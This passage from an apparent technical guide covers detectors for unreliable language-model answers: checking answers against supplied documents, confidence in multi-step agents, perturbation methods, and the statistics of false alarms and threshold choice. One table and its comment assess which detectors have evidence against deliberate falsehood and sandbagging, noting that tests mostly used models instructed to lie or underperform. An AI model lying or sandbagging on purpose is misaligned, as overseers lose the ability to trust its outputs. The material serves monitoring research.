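If the model answers from documents in the prompt, there are two things to check for each claim: whether the passage supports it and whether it is true. A faithful summary of a false document passes the first check and fails the second.

A judge that sees the passage can make the first check. The labels in MUCH offer some evidence that this works. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 assigned them using extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page, and the labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.92 between the humans). However, these figures cover only answers on which the two judges agreed. Before that filter, the agreement between the judges was 0.75, which is a better guide to how dependable one judge is. Many of the remaining disagreements with humans arose where the page didn't contain the necessary information.

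Agreement between samples helps less when the model answers from a supplied passage. Semantic entropy did only slightly better than chance when Tong and colleagues supplied the passage. A false document can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

A natural perturbation would be to remove the passage a claim cites and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the model's memory. This test would help identify unsupported citations, but an answer based on a false passage would still pass.

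### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web or running commands, and reading the results. A detector can score the final answer, the whole run or the next action. Scoring the next action matters most when that action can't be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents may act while a request is still ambiguous, or commit to outcomes that are hard to reverse. A score given only at the end of the run comes too late to prevent either.

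*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that scores for single steps don't simply add up to a score for the run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, any error ruins the run, and the agent states a confidence of 90% at each step and is right at each step in 90% of runs. Every step is then perfectly calibrated, but the share of runs that succeed depends on how the errors are spread across runs. If errors at different steps are independent, 35% of runs succeed. If the errors tend to fall in the same runs, up to 90% succeed. If no run ever contains two errors, none succeeds, because each step ruins a different tenth of the runs.

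In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early a detector can recognise a failing run. They gave five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, hard research questions and tools to search the web and read pages. The agent could make up to 80 tool calls and stated its confidence at every step. Its confidence at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no score they tested exceeded 0.60 on average, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

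Much of the difference arises because the agents often changed direction, and confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops has little to do with the final answer. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the agent changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes.

The next table gives the results of flagging every run whose stated confidence is below a threshold. Overall, 62% of runs failed.

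| When, and threshold | Failures caught | Flagged runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, below 80% | 62% | 68% |
| Halfway, below 90% | 96% | 64% |
| At the end, below 80% | 46% | 95% |
| At the end, below 90% | 76% | 88% |

Flagging runs at random would also be right 62% of the time, so the halfway flags are nearly worthless. The agents' stated confidence was also far too high, averaging 77% at the halfway point although only 31% of the runs succeeded.

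Training a classifier on five scores didn't improve early prediction. Running each task eight times and comparing the answers didn't beat final confidence on BrowseComp or its Chinese version, although one way of comparing them, semantic entropy, did slightly better on a set of expert-level exam questions. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. With both models they tested, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway and took a similar number of steps.

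This advice suits research tasks, where a wrong search does no harm. On 89 command-line tasks, where earlier actions change files and limit what the agent can do later, confidence measured halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Early warnings are also more useful on these tasks, since a restart may not undo the damage.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that an agent's stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the run. These results are a reason for anyone monitoring agents to include the step-number baseline and check calibration separately for early and late steps.

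Two other approaches use more than one step at a time. The first uses relations between steps, such as repetition and lack of progress. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) takes this approach and reports an average repetition score of 0.98 at the step where a run failed. In the second, a judge model reads the complete record of a run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) includes this as a baseline, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicting whether customer-service agents for an airline and a shop had succeeded.

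### Where perturbation has and hasn't been tried

Tests of perturbation are thin outside question answering. The next table lists the tasks on which the methods described earlier have published results.

| Task | Perturbation methods with results |
|---|---|
| Short factual answers | Rewording, added text, SHINE, FLUE, noise injection, causal robustness margin |
| Multi-step reasoning | Noise injection, FLUE, C3 |
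| Code | C3 |
| Long texts | C3; SPUQ on summaries |
| Supplied documents | Rewording, on reading comprehension |
| Agents | None of these methods |

The results for code and long texts come from changing the prompt. The papers on noise injection, FLUE and the causal robustness margin don't report tests on code, long texts or agents. Rewording an agent's task changes the steps it takes, so a changed outcome may reflect those steps more than the agent's knowledge. Each repetition also requires a complete new run, and a run that sends messages or changes files can't be repeated safely outside a test environment.

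### Which methods have evidence for which failure

The choice of method depends on the kind of unreliable answer as well as the task, because the methods differ in which kinds they can find. In the table below, "tested" means a study measured the method on that kind of answer, "argued for" means there is a reason or an example but no separate measurement, and "unsupported" means the studies discussed for that method contain no measurement, reason or example. Other studies may fill some of these gaps. Most tests in the first column used a mixture of varying and consistent errors.

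| Method | Varying error | Consistent error | Deliberate falsehood | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Tested | Tested, fails | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Token probability or entropy | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| P(True) | Tested | Tested, weak | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Verbalised confidence | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Probe | Tested | Tested | Tested on instructed lies | Unsupported |
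| Judge or second model | Tested | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | Unsupported | Unsupported | Tested, mixed results | Unsupported |
| Rewording or added text | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| SHINE | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| FLUE or noise in activations | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Causal robustness margin | Tested | Argued for | Unsupported | Unsupported |
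| LLMScan | Unsupported | Unsupported | Tested on instructed lies | Unsupported |
| Noise in weights | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Tested, mixed results |
| Rotating answer options | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Tested on one model |

No method has been tested in more than three columns, so anyone worried about both mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour will need at least two detectors. "Tested" is also weak evidence in the last two columns, because researchers mostly told the models to lie or underperform.

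### Testing a detector on real traffic

Published figures can narrow the choice, but they can't supply a threshold. That takes answers from the system the detector will watch.

1. Draw answers at random from real use and have people label them right or wrong without seeing the detector's scores.
2. Split them into two parts. Keep all answers to the same question, or from the same document, in one part, since near-copies on both sides make the detector look better than it is.
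3. Use the first part to choose the threshold and any other settings, such as the strength of the noise.
4. Apply the detector once to the second part. Report the share of wrong answers it misses and the share of right answers it flags, with separate figures for each language or topic that matters.
5. Repeat the test when the provider changes the model, when the prompt changes or when users start to ask different questions.

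The number of wrong answers limits the precision of the test. If the second part contains 50 wrong answers and the detector catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With ten wrong answers, it is about 25 points. If 5% of answers are wrong, finding 50 means labelling about 1,000. The annotators for MUCH labelled roughly 350 short claims an hour, so 1,000 answers with four claims each would take one person 11 to 12 hours.

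Labelling every flagged answer but only one in five unflagged answers saves most of the labelling work. Each error found in the unflagged sample then counts as five, and the estimate of missed errors becomes much less certain because it is based on very few cases.

The right threshold depends on what checks and errors cost. Suppose a check costs \$2 and always finds the error, and a wrong answer that gets through costs \$50. If the detector's scores are well-calibrated estimates of risk, it should flag every answer with a risk above 2 divided by 50, or 4%. If they aren't, the user can try several thresholds on the first part of the data and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

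### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and gives false alarms on 10% of the right ones. It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, 135 in total, so only 30% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of the right answers, the share of alarms that are correct is

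$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies the same detector to models that make more or fewer mistakes.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

A detector that seems precise on a weak model may therefore raise mostly false alarms on a strong one, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both. In the agent results, 88% of the end-of-run flags at the 90% threshold were correct, but 62% of the runs had failed. Those averages imply that the detector flagged about 17% of the successful runs. If it kept the same rates on an agent that failed only 5% of the time, fewer than one flag in five would be correct. CCP, which caught 48% of wrong claims at a 10% false alarm rate, would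 do about as badly on a text in which 5% of claims were wrong.

A detector can still be useful when 70% of its alarms are false. In the first example, checking the 135 flagged answers finds one error for every 3.4 checks, compared with one in 20 when checking at random. The 865 unflagged answers contain ten errors, a rate of 1.2%, compared with 5% across all answers. At the prices above, checking only the flagged answers costs \$770, including the missed errors, compared with \$2,500 for checking nothing and \$2,000 for checking everything.

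### Testing whether a second detector helps

Two detectors with similar AUROCs may catch the same errors or quite different ones. The user can check by running both on the same labelled answers and counting the errors caught by both, by only one, or by neither. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are wrong and the counts are as follows.

| | Second detector flags | Second detector misses |
|---|---|---|
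| First detector flags | 66 | 14 |
| First detector misses | 4 | 16 |

Of 100 errors, the first detector catches 80 and the second catches 70. If they failed independently, the second would catch about 70% of the 20 errors that the first misses, or 14. It catches only four, so the two detectors tend to miss the same errors. How much the second detector adds to the first depends on its catch rate among those 20 errors, which can't be inferred from its overall catch rate.

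Flagging every answer that either detector flags raises the number of errors caught from 80 to 84, but it also adds false alarms. If the first detector flags 190 correct answers and the second adds 110 more, the pair flags 384 answers in total. For a fair test, the pair should be compared with the first detector alone at a threshold loose enough that it also flags 384 answers. If the first detector then catches 86 errors, running the second wastes computation.

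If the pair catches more errors than the loosened single detector at the same number of flags, the difference may still be luck. Only errors that one option catches and the other misses help to judge this. If the pair alone catches 12 errors and the single detector alone catches four, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. That is encouraging but not conclusive, and more labelled errors would help to settle it.

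The same rule applies to detectors that merge several scores with fitted weights. The user should fit the weights on one part of the data and compare the merged score with the best single score on the other. The agent study and the mixed results of adding the causal robustness margin to token entropy show that merging doesn't guarantee a gain.

It also helps to know what kind of errors only the second detector catches. Repeating each wrongly answered question ten times will show which errors the model makes consistently. If the second detector's extra catches are mostly consistent errors, the user can run it only on answers that pass the agreement check, which takes less compute than running it on every answer. If a judge model supplies the labels, people should check at least the answers on which the two detectors disagree.
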